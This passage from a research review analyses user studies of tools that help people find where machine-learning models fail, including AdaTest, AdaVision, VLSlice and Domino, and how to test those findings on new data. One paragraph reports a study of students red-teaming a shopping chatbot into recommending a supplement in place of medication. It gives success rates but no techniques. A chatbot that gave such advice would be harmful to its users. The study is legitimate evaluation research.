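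Divisi also guards against selection bias by searching for groups in one part of the data and displaying results from another. *Tempo* (2025), a tool for planning predictive models, does the same because testing many groups produces false discoveries. Divisi's protection is incomplete because users can re-rank the groups by their results on the second part. If they sort by error rate and read the top of the list, they are again picking the worst of many groups, and the error rates shown for those groups will tend to be too high.

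In a study of Divisi with 13 data scientists, six wrote their own rules to test hypotheses. One had expected flight delays to be the main complaint of dissatisfied airline passengers and wrote a rule to check. Five wondered whether features appeared in the rules because of chance or spurious correlations, which Divisi could not show. Sivaraman and colleagues recorded the participants' conclusions but didn't measure whether those conclusions were correct.

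## Studying tools that let the user steer the search for failures

Someone who reads a finished slice has to guess what its photos share and then find more photos to check the guess. With an adaptive testing tool, a user who suspects that a model misses bicycles in snow can ask for more photos of them, see immediately which ones the model misses, and change the description if the guess was wrong. Controlled studies of these tools report large gains, in some cases five or ten times as many failures found per minute. But they mostly count failures and rarely test what people believe about the model afterwards.

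### How the loop works

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) introduced AdaTest, a tool for models that process text, in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. A *test* is an input together with an expectation about the output. For example, a sentiment classifier, which labels text as positive, neutral or negative, shouldn't label "I am a racial minority" as negative. The user works on one topic at a time, and each round has five steps:

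1. AdaTest picks about seven tests from the topic, favouring those the model failed or nearly failed, and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model (GPT-3 in these studies) continues the list, usually with 25 to 150 new tests.
3. AdaTest runs the new tests on the model and sorts them by how badly it fails.
4. The user reads the top few and accepts those that are valid and belong to the topic.
5. The accepted tests become candidates for the next prompt.

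The fourth step needs a person because the language model's expectations are often wrong. For example, one expectation was that "I am tired of being silenced" shouldn't be classified as negative, but a classifier that labels it negative is correct.

With AdaTest, the search can start from tests that the model passes. One user wanted negative reviews that a classifier would mistake for positive ones. The classifier gave "This is not good" a 0% chance of being positive. Over the following rounds, the user accepted suggestions about pizza (28%) and Thai escargot (60%), then reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier called positive with 94% confidence. When the user has exhausted a topic, AdaTest can also suggest new ones.

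AdaVision, the version for images by Gao and colleagues, retrieves pictures instead of writing sentences. The user types a topic such as "stop sign", and the tool fetches the closest matches, as judged by CLIP, from a collection of five billion web images. The user marks some of them as passed, failed or off-topic. For the next round, AdaVision picks up to three of the images that belong to the topic, each with a probability proportional to

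1 − y × s

where y is 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and s is the model's confidence. An image that the model got wrong with 90% confidence has a weight of 1.9, and one that it got right with the same confidence has a weight of 0.1, so the tool is 19 times as likely to pick the failure. It averages the chosen images' embeddings, with random weights, into a single embedding and mixes that with the embedding of the topic's name:

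query = [sin((1 − λ)α) × images + sin(λα) × name] / sin α

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. When λ is close to 1, the search finds pictures close to the words "stop sign". When λ is close to 0, it finds pictures that resemble the failures, perhaps signs half covered in snow.

Two small classifiers, retrained each round on the user's labels, rank likely failures first and likely off-topic images last. GPT-3 proposes new topics in response to prompts, such as a request to list conditions that would make a stop sign hard to see. Its input also includes the topics that have produced the most failures so far.

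Gao and colleagues first tested the image search without users. For 12 broad topics, such as stop signs on the road, one of the researchers labelled the first 100 images that each method retrieved. Once the adaptive search had a few failures to work from, it found more than a search on the topic's name alone.

### Ten experts and a strong baseline

Ribeiro and Lundberg recruited ten people with a background in machine learning and language processing to compare AdaTest with CheckList, an earlier testing tool. The participants tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2, an early language model used here for autocomplete. They did eight tasks of eight minutes each, covering four combinations of model and topic once with each tool. Every task began with four tests that the model passed.

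Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. Users write tests for each capability on a list of those a language model should have, such as handling negation or typing errors. They can write a template with gaps for a verb and a noun, and CheckList produces a sentence for every combination of words. CheckList was a strong baseline for AdaTest, since practitioners who used it in its own user study had found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't. Ribeiro and Lundberg also built a web interface for CheckList to match AdaTest's, so that people could see the model's output as they typed.

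Participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest. Each person used both tools on the same four combinations, which gives 40 comparisons. AdaTest did worse in only one of them, by a single test. Because the difference was so consistent, the small number of participants matters less than usual.

Participants tested the same topic with both tools, so they could have typed failures they found with the first tool into the second. Randomizing the order of the tools only partly balances this, because AdaTest turned up more failures, so people had more to carry over from AdaTest to CheckList than the other way around. Any such carryover would have made AdaTest's advantage look smaller than it was.

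The exact multiple is less certain because it depends on how the researchers counted. They removed invalid tests and near-duplicates, sensibly, because a template can produce a hundred failing sentences that differ by one word. A strict filter would reduce those hundred to one, while a loose one might leave dozens. Ribeiro and Lundberg don't say how similar two tests had to be to count as duplicates, so another team could repeat the experiment faithfully and get a multiple of three or eight.

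GPT-3 also dates from 2020. A current language model would probably write a larger share of valid tests, and the models tested today would fail fewer of the simple ones, so the figure of five describes the loop as it worked in 2022.

### Twenty-four people without technical training

AdaTest's second study had 24 participants in the United States with no background in programming, data science or machine learning. Half called themselves progressive and half conservative. They tested a model that websites use to moderate comments by rating how toxic they are, and looked for harmless political statements that it would flag. Ribeiro and Lundberg told them to write only things they would feel comfortable posting themselves.

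Each participant worked on two topics, left-wing opinions and right-wing opinions, in random order. For each topic, they spent five minutes writing statements by hand, in an interface that updated the model's rating at every keystroke, and then ten minutes using AdaTest. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as they did by hand.

Participants always used the manual interface first, so part of the gain may come from practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate how large that part could be by comparing the two manual sessions. People found failures up to 2.5 times as fast in the second session, after 15 minutes of testing the model, ten of them with AdaTest. If practice accounts for a factor of 2.5, AdaTest still accounts for a factor of four.

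Ribeiro and Lundberg call this a loose upper bound, but the two manual sessions covered different topics, so comparing them captures general skill at making the model fail and misses much of what people learned about a particular topic. A participant who found by hand that the model fails on a certain phrase about gun control could use that phrase a minute later in AdaTest, on the same topic, but it might be useless in the other manual session. The unequal session lengths may also have helped AdaTest, because an adaptive search speeds up once it has some failures to build on. Randomising the order and giving both tools ten minutes would have removed both problems.

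The study also included a useful check on what participants counted as a failure. Participants testing the topic that didn't match their own politics had to imagine what someone on the other side might reasonably post. Six additional participants then judged whether they could see themselves posting the statements written for their own side. They accepted statements twice as often when the writer shared their politics as when the writer was only pretending to.

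This matters for any study that counts failures. Suppose a progressive finds 20 failures on each topic, and the raters accept 16 of the left-wing statements but only 8 of the right-wing ones. The raw counts are equal, although 12 of the 20 right-wing "failures" are comments that few conservatives would write. It may also be correct for a moderation model to flag those comments.

### Does the adaptive part matter?

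A new tool usually differs from its baseline in many ways at once. Gao and colleagues compared AdaVision with a reduced version of it to find out whether adaptation itself helps. The reduced version had the same interface, image collection and CLIP search, and it showed the model's output for every image. It didn't suggest topics, label images automatically or search near confirmed failures.

All 40 participants had taken a graduate course in machine learning, computer vision or language processing. Sixteen tested a strong image classifier on bananas and brooms, 16 tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model on kitchen and primary school scenes. After ten minutes of practice on a third category, each person did one round with each version, in random order and on a different category each time.

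The definitions of failure were narrow. If a photo showed a banana in a bowl and the classifier answered "bowl", the answer counted as a pass. In the captioning task, participants imagined a visually impaired customer and ignored mistakes about number, colour, gender and age.

People found nearly twice as many failures with the adaptive version. All three differences were statistically significant, with standardised effect sizes of 0.59 for classification, 0.88 for detection and 0.97 for captioning. The published test statistics imply that these effect sizes are the average gain divided by the standard deviation of the participants' gains. If those gains follow a bell curve, about 72% of people would find more failures with the adaptive version in classification, 81% in detection and 83% in captioning, though the captioning figure is based on only eight people.

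Gao and colleagues also counted *bugs*, meaning topics in which a participant collected at least ten failures (eight in the detection task, where rounds were shorter). The published totals give this breakdown of the 40 participants:

| Bugs found in one round | Adaptive version | Reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 24 |
| One | 16 | 15 |
| Two or more | 12 | 1 |

Finding several different bugs in one round was almost impossible without adaptation. Even with it, three in ten people who had studied the subject found none in 15 or 20 minutes.

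The reduced version lacks three features, so the study can't show which one people need. The experiment on 12 topics suggests that searching near failures helps by itself. Topic suggestions probably help too, since 24 of the 34 people who used them found them useful, though this is only their opinion. A company that wanted to build a simpler tool would need a study that removes one feature at a time.

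### Collecting more images without finding more patterns

*VLSlice* describes an interactive tool for finding biased associations in CLIP, rather than wrong answers. The user enters two captions, such as "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a CEO". The tool takes the images that best match the first caption (3,000 in the user study) and ranks them by how well they match each caption. An image's score is its percentile for the second caption minus its percentile for the first. A photo at the 50th percentile for "person" and the 80th for "CEO" scores 0.30, which means CLIP associates it with "CEO" more strongly than its match to "person" would predict.

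VLSlice groups images that look alike and have similar scores. A user who notices a cluster of men in suits with high scores can save it as a slice and ask for similar clusters. The user can also ask for *counterfactual clusters*, which look like the slice but have scores of the opposite sign. For a slice of people in glasses with positive scores, the counterfactuals showed women in glasses with negative scores. So the slice had captured only men in glasses, and the claim that CLIP associates glasses with being a CEO was too broad.

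Counterfactual clusters show a user that exceptions exist, but not how common they are. To show that, VLSlice can plot every image in the working set by its score and its similarity to the slice.

In the user study, 22 people with training or experience in AI worked on two tasks of 15 minutes each, one about CEOs and one about "nice" houses. Some used VLSlice, and the others used a plain list sorted by score. These are the averages per participant:

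| | Sorted list | VLSlice |
|---|---|---|
| Slices, CEO task | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Slices, house task | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Images collected, CEO task | 107 | 141 |
| Images collected, house task | 87 | 211 |
| Coherence (F1), CEO task | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Coherence (F1), house task | 0.20 | 0.46 |

For the coherence score, researchers took up to eight images from a slice, replaced as many as two with images from outside it, and asked annotators to spot the replacements. VLSlice raised the F1 score by 0.215 (p = 0.006), in addition to the 85 or so extra images per task. Its users also found 0.6 more slices per task, but that difference wasn't significant (p = 0.295). Neither was the change in the number of images they overlooked (p = 0.35), which fell in the CEO task and rose in the house task.

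The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real gain of one slice per task. It clearly shows that VLSlice helps people build bigger and cleaner collections for patterns they notice, but it is much weaker evidence that VLSlice helps them notice more patterns.

The sorted list may also have made people overconfident. Several of its users saved a slice as "formal wear" that contained only men in suits. One VLSlice user started the same way, but after seeing the counterfactuals renamed the slice "men in suits" and looked for women's formal clothes. Yet the two groups' ratings of how coherent their own slices were differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale.

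### Many failures can amount to one finding

A failure is just one input that the model gets wrong, so people can collect many failures without reaching a correct hypothesis.

The failures a user finds may all come from one narrow pattern. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker with no technical background to find English sentences that a commercial system translated into Portuguese with the wrong gender. This person split 20 minutes between AdaTest and searching by hand, and found 32 failures with AdaTest and four without it. The AdaTest failures had 30 different subjects and 27 different predicates, but the researchers had named the problem before the session, so all 32 were examples of the system getting gender wrong. Someone who found only a gender error, a lost negation and a garbled idiom would have a lower count but would know about more kinds of failure.

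The CheckList study by Ribeiro and colleagues illustrates how far the two kinds of count can diverge. Eighteen practitioners spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Six had no help, six got the list of capabilities, and six got both the list and the templates.

| Average per participant | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
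| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

(A "test" here is a whole set of examples of one behaviour, and participants judged for themselves which bugs were worth fixing. A new user who rated the bugs afterwards gave nearly the same totals.)

Templates gave people about 40 times as many examples per test, but the number of bugs they found rose only from 5.5 to 6.2. Most of the improvement came from CheckList's list of what to test. If the study had counted failing examples instead of bugs, it would have concluded that the templates were the more valuable half of CheckList.

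A count of failures also doesn't show how often the model fails. AdaTest shows the likeliest failures first, so even if the model fails 15 of the 20 tests a user reads, its failure rate for the topic could still be very low. One topic in the expert study was sentences that are clearly positive. Ribeiro and colleagues had earlier measured a 4% failure rate for the same classifier on a test that included such sentences, yet the experts found many failures in this topic, including "I really like this place", which the classifier called neutral.

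Both results can be right. If the true rate is 4%, then "the model underperforms on clearly positive sentences" is false at any threshold above four points, including the 20 that Johnson and colleagues used. A narrower hypothesis might be true. The classifier was correct about "I really *liked* this place", so perhaps it has trouble with the present tense. But to form that hypothesis, a user has to compare failures with similar sentences that the model gets right, and users get no credit for finding those.

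The length of the session also affects the number of failures found. A tool that takes six minutes to set up and then yields four failures a minute would produce eight in an eight-minute session, while one that yields three a minute from the start would produce 24. In half an hour, the first would produce 96 and the second 90. CheckList asks people to think about capabilities and write templates before they get any results, so eight-minute tasks don't suit it, and its own study gave people two hours.

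Gao and colleagues told participants to change topics after eight or ten failures so that they wouldn't keep collecting examples of one pattern. The rule is sensible, but it makes the number of bugs depend on the threshold. If the threshold is ten, a participant who finds nine failures in each of three topics has found no bugs, despite finding 27 failures. Reaching the threshold also doesn't show that the topic's name describes the failures correctly. The search moves towards images that resemble earlier failures, so ten failures on "bicycles in snow" might have occurred because the bicycles were photographed from behind. Gao and colleagues measured failure rates on new images only in a separate comparison with Domino.

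Counting failures has advantages. Nobody has to retrieve photos or decide where "far away" begins, because the user has already seen the model fail on each input. The failures can go straight into a training set. Sometimes even a single failure is useful. For example, a company that sells a sentiment classifier will want to know that it rates "I am a racial minority" as negative, regardless of its overall failure rate.

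Researchers could measure both with fairly little effort. At the end of each round, participants could write down where they think the model fails, and the researchers could test those statements on inputs the tool did not help choose.

### Newer studies of AI-assisted auditing

Controlled studies from 2025 and 2026 use more capable AI assistants, and they still mostly measure what people find during the session.

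Suggestions can make people explore more while recording less. In *Vipera*, Huang, Eslami and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people, four of them experts in auditing, to look for problems in the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Each person used three interfaces for 15 minutes each. Everyone began with a basic interface and ended with the full tool, which adds a diagram of what the images contain and suggestions from a language model. In between, half used a version with only the diagram and half used a version with only the suggestions.

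With suggestions, people tried more prompts and more *criteria*, which are questions asked of every image, such as how old the people in it look. But the language model wrote 78% of the criteria in the full tool, so the number of criteria partly measures the tool's output. Huang and colleagues also counted the charts and images people bookmarked, as a rough measure of insights. The count fell from 1.2 per prompt with the basic interface to 0.8 with the full tool.

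The counts may have fallen because people spent their time exploring instead of documenting, as Huang and colleagues suggest. The fixed order is another possible cause. By the third session people had already audited the same generator for half an hour, and a few said it was getting hard to find anything new. Huang and colleagues chose this order because people who had seen the full tool first might have judged the basic one by what it lacked. The order avoids that bias in the ratings but makes the counts harder to compare across sessions.

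The full tool also labels images automatically, and many participants noticed that some labels were wrong. Only about half tried to correct them, and many ended up trusting the wrong results. An auditor could therefore draw a false conclusion from the tool's charts despite having seen the evidence against it.

An assistant that helps judge the answers creates a more serious measurement problem. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students tried to get a shopping chatbot to misbehave, for example to recommend a supplement in place of medication. The students spent 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI agents, which proposed messages, flagged possible failures in the replies and drafted the report. About half started with the agents.

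The average success rate per message rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them. In total, students had 11 successes in 248 messages without help and 51 in 310 with it. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and 35 had no success either way. Students sent only about four messages per condition, so one lucky message could change a student's rate by about 25 points, but the overall difference is too large to be due to chance.

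What it means is harder to say, because the students themselves decided what counted as a success, and with the agents they did so after seeing an AI's verdict. The agent that looked for failures flagged 89% of the replies. Students gave the same type of failure as the agent for 96% of the flagged replies, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. (They must have recorded a type of failure even for many messages they considered unsuccessful, or there would have been far more than 51 successes.)

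Messages that students wrote themselves succeeded 4.4% of the time without the agents and 12.9% of the time with them. Park and colleagues suggest that students picked up ideas from the agents' proposals, and some students said so. But the same rise would appear if the flags had made students readier to call a reply a failure. If that explains the whole rise, the only remaining evidence that the agents helped is that their messages succeeded more often (19.1% of the time) than the students' own, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.165).

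Some of the flags surely pointed to real failures that students would have overlooked, in which case the higher figure is more accurate. Raters who don't know which condition a conversation came from could determine which figure is right, and Park and colleagues recommend using such raters in future studies.

Breadth improved less than the success rate. With the agents, the average student tried 3.3 kinds of attack instead of 2.5. The number of failure types they covered rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, and this increase was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Six students also said the proposals had narrowed their thinking, and one began writing messages in the agent's style.

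ExCritique (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) is a tool that leaves the final judgement to the user. It displays thousands of explanations that a vision-language model generated for its answers about images, along with automatic quality scores. Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners used both ExCritique and a spreadsheet-style interface to look for flawed explanations and doubtful scores. With ExCritique, they identified more examples with potential issues and reported understanding the explanations and scores better.

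Some participants preferred the simpler spreadsheet for studying a single case closely. The issues are also only "potential", because the automatic scores can be wrong. If a wrong score led a participant to believe that a good explanation had a problem, that would have raised ExCritique's total.

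## Testing discovered failures on new data

The failure rate that a user sees during an adaptive search can be far above the true rate. Suppose a classifier gets 5% of photos of brooms in closets wrong, and a search tool is ten times as likely to show a photo the model gets wrong as one it gets right. Among the photos on the screen, the failure rate will be

(10 × 0.05) / (10 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95) ≈ 34%

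To find the true rate, researchers have to collect other photos of brooms in closets without regard to whether the model fails on them. If they reuse the original photos, they are using the same data to decide what to test and then to test it, which *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) calls circular analysis, or "double dipping."

Reserving one test set at the start helps only for a while. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a test set gives a valid estimate if whatever it tests was chosen independently of it. If a user checks "brooms in closets", sees the result and changes the description to "brooms in dark closets", the new description depends on the test set. Counting the attempts and correcting for them doesn't fully solve this, because each new description depends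 on the earlier results. Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm that sits between the analyst and the reserved data. It only confirms a result from the analyst's working data if the reserved data agree, and otherwise releases the reserved-data figure with random noise added. With photographs, it's usually simpler to collect more.

### What makes a fresh sample fair

The user has to settle the wording of the failure description before anyone draws the sample. The search should then use only that wording, not the model's answers, and exclude photos the user has already seen and near-copies of them. Whoever decides which photos match shouldn't know which ones the model got wrong.

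Testing on new photos from the same collection shows whether the failure appeared only by chance in the photos the tool searched. Testing on photos from elsewhere also shows whether the failure extends beyond that collection, which a company needs to know if its customers' photos look different.

Failures can survive the easier of these tests quite well. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, tag every photo automatically and search for combinations of up to four tags on which a model does badly. With around 100 tags per class, there are about four million possible combinations, so some would look bad by chance. To limit this, they require at least 30 photos per group and an accuracy at least 30 points below the class average. On photos of 17 kinds of animal, they found 132 failing groups. On new photos from the same source, 86% of those groups still had a drop of at least 25 points.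 (The groups overlap, so there are fewer than 132 separate findings. Cats tagged "tiger" and "walk" have exactly the same accuracy as cats tagged "bengal tiger" and "walk".)

A statistical test on the original data is a weaker safeguard than a test on new data. Zhang and colleagues check whether errors rise as objects fit a hypothesis better. They measure the rise in a series of overlapping windows, which may contain as few as five objects, and use the steepest. The steepest of many slopes can easily be large by chance.

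### AdaVision's topics against Domino's captions

Gao and colleagues define a bug as a topic where the model fails far more often than usual on photos drawn from it. Their user study counted failures instead. In a separate experiment, they tested whether topics from AdaVision and captions from Domino met the original definition.

The researchers used six ImageNet categories: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. Each method supplied five descriptions per category, or 30 in all. For each description, the researchers searched LAION-5B, the web collection that AdaVision uses, and labelled the first 50 photos that matched, leaving out any that AdaVision's users had already seen. They counted a failure when the model named an object that wasn't in the photo.

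Domino's descriptions came from two captioning methods. One is Domino's usual method, with phrases that the language model BERT produces by filling gaps in templates such as "a photo of banana and …". The other uses an image-captioning model, OFA, to describe every photo in the slice, and keeps the single caption closest to the slice's average. These are the average failure rates:

| Source of the photos | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
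|---|---|---|
| Generic description ("a photo of a banana") | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 11.5% | 23.7% |
| Domino, BERT captions | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, OFA captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision topics | 28.5% | 56.9% |

AdaVision's users had tested only ViT-H/14, the stronger of the two classifiers, but their topics were also hard for ResNet-50. The users had therefore probably found photos that are difficult for many classifiers rather than failures specific to ViT-H/14. Domino ran separately on each model.

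The Domino figures also leave out many captions. Gao and colleagues judged 61.6% of the BERT captions and 33.3% of the OFA captions to be nonsensical or unrelated to the category. BERT produced "a photo of skiing at sandal" and seems to have treated some object names as surnames, as in "a photo of violinist jenny broom".

A caption can make sense and still be of little use for finding more failures. Anyone could collect photos to match the OFA caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom", but ViT-H/14 failed on only five of 50 such photos (10%). The caption presumably describes one photo in the slice accurately, but the woman and the chair may have nothing to do with why the model failed. A developer who collected more photos like it would mostly get ones that the model already handles correctly.

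### How fair was the comparison?

Gao and colleagues describe Domino's failure rates as close to the baselines. That is true of the ImageNet baseline, but ImageNet scoring marks an answer wrong even if it names another object in the photo, which raises the failure rate for reasons unrelated to slices. The generic description is a better comparison because it uses the same definition of failure and the same web collection. On ViT-H/14, the failure rate for Domino's BERT captions was more than six times the rate for the generic description.

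Even that may overstate Domino's performance. A photo of a banana beside a bottle of wine is more cluttered than a typical photo of a banana, so almost any specific description might raise the failure rate. Captions for random groups of photos would have been a useful extra baseline.

AdaVision selected the five topics per category with the most failures. It then measured their failure rates again on new photos, so chance runs of failures during the search don't inflate the results. But the 28.5% failure rate is only for the topics with the most failures in a session, and the model probably fails less often on a user's average topic. Domino also selected its output, returning the best five of 25 candidate slices.

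One of the researchers ran the sessions for candles and wine bottles, which supplied ten of the 30 topics. Someone who helped build AdaVision may use it unusually well. If those ten topics averaged a 50% failure rate, the other 20 would average about 18%, still roughly twice Domino's rate. The remaining four categories had one user each, so the comparison includes only six sessions, no matter how many photos the researchers labelled. That is too few to tell whether AdaVision's higher failure rate comes from the tool or from the skill of a few users.

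The source of the test photos also gave AdaVision an advantage, because its users had searched the same collection with the same kind of model. To prepare for a later experiment, Gao and colleagues collected 50 photos from Google Images for each AdaVision topic, which provide a partial check. ViT-H/14 failed on 23.3% of them, compared with 27.4% of a sample from LAION-5B, so most of the failures weren't peculiar to one collection. Gao and colleagues report no such check for Domino's captions.

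Failures that recur on new data may still not matter in practice. About a quarter of AdaVision's topics involve toys, clip art, ornaments or people flying on brooms. Domino could find only failures in ImageNet's validation photos, which may be closer to the images a particular product will receive.

The largest imbalance is in human effort. A person spent 20 minutes per category using AdaVision and could drop a description as soon as the model started getting the photos right. Nobody read Domino's slices, which were described by an automatic captioner. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a person could have done with Domino in 20 minutes.

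### Why did people do so much better with Domino?

In the controlled experiment by Johnson and colleagues, 73% of the testable hypotheses that people wrote from Domino's slices were correct. The two studies differ in almost everything except the algorithm:

| | Johnson and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who described the slices | Students | BERT and OFA |
| Model tested | ResNet-18 | ViT-H/14, ResNet-50 |
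| Photos per class for Domino to sort | Probably over 1,000 | 50 |
| Weight on errors (γ) | 10 | 40 |
| Source of the test photos | The set that Domino sorted | A different collection |
| Measure of success | Share with a gap above 20 points | Average failure rate |

A different measure of success can't explain the contrast by itself. To pass Johnson and colleagues' test, a caption needs a gap above 20 points, which requires a failure rate above 20%, or at least 22% with 50 photos. On ViT-H/14, the BERT average of 8.6% comes from about 11 usable captions, so at most four can have reached 22%. The OFA average of 7.3% comes from about 15, so at most five can have. At most about a third of the captions would therefore have passed.

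The strength of the model matters more. When a model fails on just 1.3% of ordinary photos, a 20-point gap means a failure rate at least 16 times as high. ResNet-50 failed on 15.7% of ordinary photos, which makes it roughly comparable to the model in Johnson and colleagues' study, but Domino's captions raised its failure rate by only 5 to 10 points. The weaker model did, however, make the OFA captions more usable. In the lists in the paper's appendix, 7 of 30 captions were nonsensical for ResNet-50, compared with 13 of 30 for ViT-H/14.

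The small amount of data is a more serious explanation. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photos per class, and ViT-H/14 got about six of them wrong in a typical category. Domino divided those 50 photos into 25 candidate slices, an average of two photos each. With its usual setting of γ = 10, the chosen slices contained no errors, so Gao and colleagues raised γ to 40, which can make slices less coherent. A careful human reader might not have learned much from these slices either. Because validation sets can be small, *HiBug2* also predicts failures outside them, for example by replacing one tag of a failing group with a similar tag. Testing on new photos is even more necessary for these predictions, since no errors support them yet.

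The 73% may also be too high because Johnson and colleagues tested hypotheses on the photos that Domino had sorted. Gao and colleagues' test was stricter in this respect.

But the best-supported explanation is that the captions were bad. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' own benchmark, where the right name for each slice was known, Domino ranked that name or a synonym first in only 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (2023) reports captions that mentioned coast guards and mammoths when no photo in the slice showed any. Rezaei and colleagues ran Domino on their animal photos, and its captions for groups of foxes included "a photo of the titanic sinking". They had thousands of photos per class, so a shortage of photos can't explain those captions. When they used Domino's captions to find new photos, the model did better on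 those photos than on the original slices. Rezaei and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but Domino's developers report weak captions too.

People also had information that the captioners lacked. They had already seen ordinary photos of the class, and they looked at the slice as a whole, whereas OFA described one photo at a time.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Researchers could settle most of this by having people and models describe the same slices. They would run Domino on a weak model and a strong one, with 50 photos per class and again with 1,000. For each slice, people, the two older captioners and a current vision-language model would each get the same photos from the slice and the same ordinary photos of the class, and write one description. The researchers would test every description on unseen photos from the original collection and on photos from a different one.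 The people labelling these photos wouldn't know who or what had written the description, or whether the model had classified the photo correctly.

Each description should get the same two scores, its performance gap and whether that gap exceeds τ, with untestable descriptions counted as failures. If people's descriptions score higher than the captioners' on the same slices, then who writes the description affects the result. If both groups' scores fall when the photos come from a different collection, the original 73% depended partly on the choice of test photos.

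The researchers should also test the slices without using the captions. Domino can assign new photos to a slice by their embeddings, as long as the assignment ignores the model's predictions. If the model often fails on those photos but not on photos that match the caption, the caption describes the slice poorly. If the model does well on both, the slice probably arose by chance in the photos Domino sorted, and a better caption wouldn't have helped.

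If people were right about 70% of the time and captioners 40%, around 40 independent slices per condition would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five. Researchers could start smaller by running the captioners on the 20 Domino slices that Johnson and colleagues' participants saw and checking the captions by the original procedure. The model, slices and scoring would then stay the same. Checking each captioner would require looking at no more than 1,600 photos, up to 80 for each of the 20 captions.

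## Following a finding into a repair or a decision

Suppose a test on new photos has confirmed the hypothesis that the company's detector misses stop signs in snow, and the company now wants to act on this. Most of the evidence on whether acting on such findings works comes from repairs that researchers made themselves. There seems to be only one published case in which practitioners found failures with one of these tools, repaired their own model and had the result measured.

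### What makes a finding actionable

A finding is actionable if someone can recognise the group in new data, can do something about the failure, and can do it in a way that helps without making the model worse elsewhere. A true hypothesis can fail any of these conditions.

How someone has to recognise the group depends on what they plan to do. To retrain the detector, the company needs to find snowy photos only once, and a person can check them. To hand control back to the driver whenever the detector is unreliable, the car has to recognise the situation on the road, without knowing the right answer. This is possible for snow but much harder for "tennis rackets without people", because when a detector misses a racket, the system has no sign that the photo contained one. The product could only warn on every photo without people, most of which contain no racket.

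The remedies depend on who controls the model. Its owner can retrain it or, if it is a language model, rewrite its instructions. A customer who rents a commercial model, such as the Google detector in the AdaVision study, can usually only restrict its use, warn people or switch to another one. Even an owner may lack the labels needed for retraining. AdaVision's pass and fail marks are enough to retrain a classifier, as Gao and colleagues point out, but retraining a detector also requires someone to draw the correct box around each missed object.

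Retraining can also introduce new failures. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, discuss why developers often leave known failures unfixed. They cite interviews with practitioners who fixed one problem and then saw the model fail in unrelated ways, and a study in which practitioners avoided updates because they feared this would happen.

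An average can hide such damage as easily as it hid the original failure. *AgentFixer* (2026), which repairs language model agents by refining their prompts, therefore counts improved and worsened tasks separately. Its repairs raised the success rate of one GPT model from 47% to 50%. On 204 tasks, that is a net gain of about six, which could mean six tasks fixed and none broken, or 30 fixed and 24 broken. (It reports that few tasks got worse.)

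### Researchers repair an image classifier

Gao and colleagues tried to repair ViT-H/14 using the 30 AdaVision topics, from six ImageNet categories, that they had compared with Domino's captions. They *fine-tuned* the model, meaning that they trained it a little further, on 20 images from each topic, or 600 in all. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 images from generic searches such as "an image of banana". These are the accuracies before and after:

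| Test images | Before | After 600 generic images | After 600 topic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images of the 30 topics, LAION-5B | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| New images of the 30 topics, Google | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| 12 other failing topics | 61.0% | 65.6% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet, all categories | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |

The topic images raised accuracy on the repaired topics by 18.6 points, but the generic images raised it by 9.9, so more than half of the gain came from training on any web images of these six categories. Without this comparison, a reader would have credited the whole gain to the failures that users found.

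It's odd that generic images helped so much, because the model already got nearly 99% of such images right. All the training images showed one of just six of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so training on them probably made the model more likely to predict "banana" or "broom" whatever the image. This raises accuracy on any test where every picture contains one of the six.

That kind of improvement could come at the expense of other categories, so Gao and colleagues also tested 19 *control topics*, which resemble the repaired topics but have a different correct answer. The model had often labelled lemons next to tea as consommé, a clear soup, so one control topic was consommé itself. If the model had simply learned to answer "lemon" for anything that looks like tea, it would now get the soup wrong. Other controls were a witch with a cauldron (to match witches on brooms), a person holding a mop,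 and an empty wine rack. Average accuracy on the controls didn't fall. (An appendix gives the final figure as 91.2% instead of 91.9%, which makes no practical difference.)

Overall ImageNet accuracy is a much weaker check. If ten of the 1,000 categories each lost five points, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.05 points, which rounding might hide. The control topics cover the areas where damage is most likely, although their average could still mask a drop in one of them.

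The training images and the first set of test images both came from LAION-5B, so the model could have learned something specific to that collection. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested it on their Google images, after removing near-copies. The advantage of topic images over generic ones was 7.7 points there, compared with 8.7 on LAION-5B, so most of the repair carried over. The repair also extended to 12 failing topics that were not in the training set, such as curling brooms and lace sandals.

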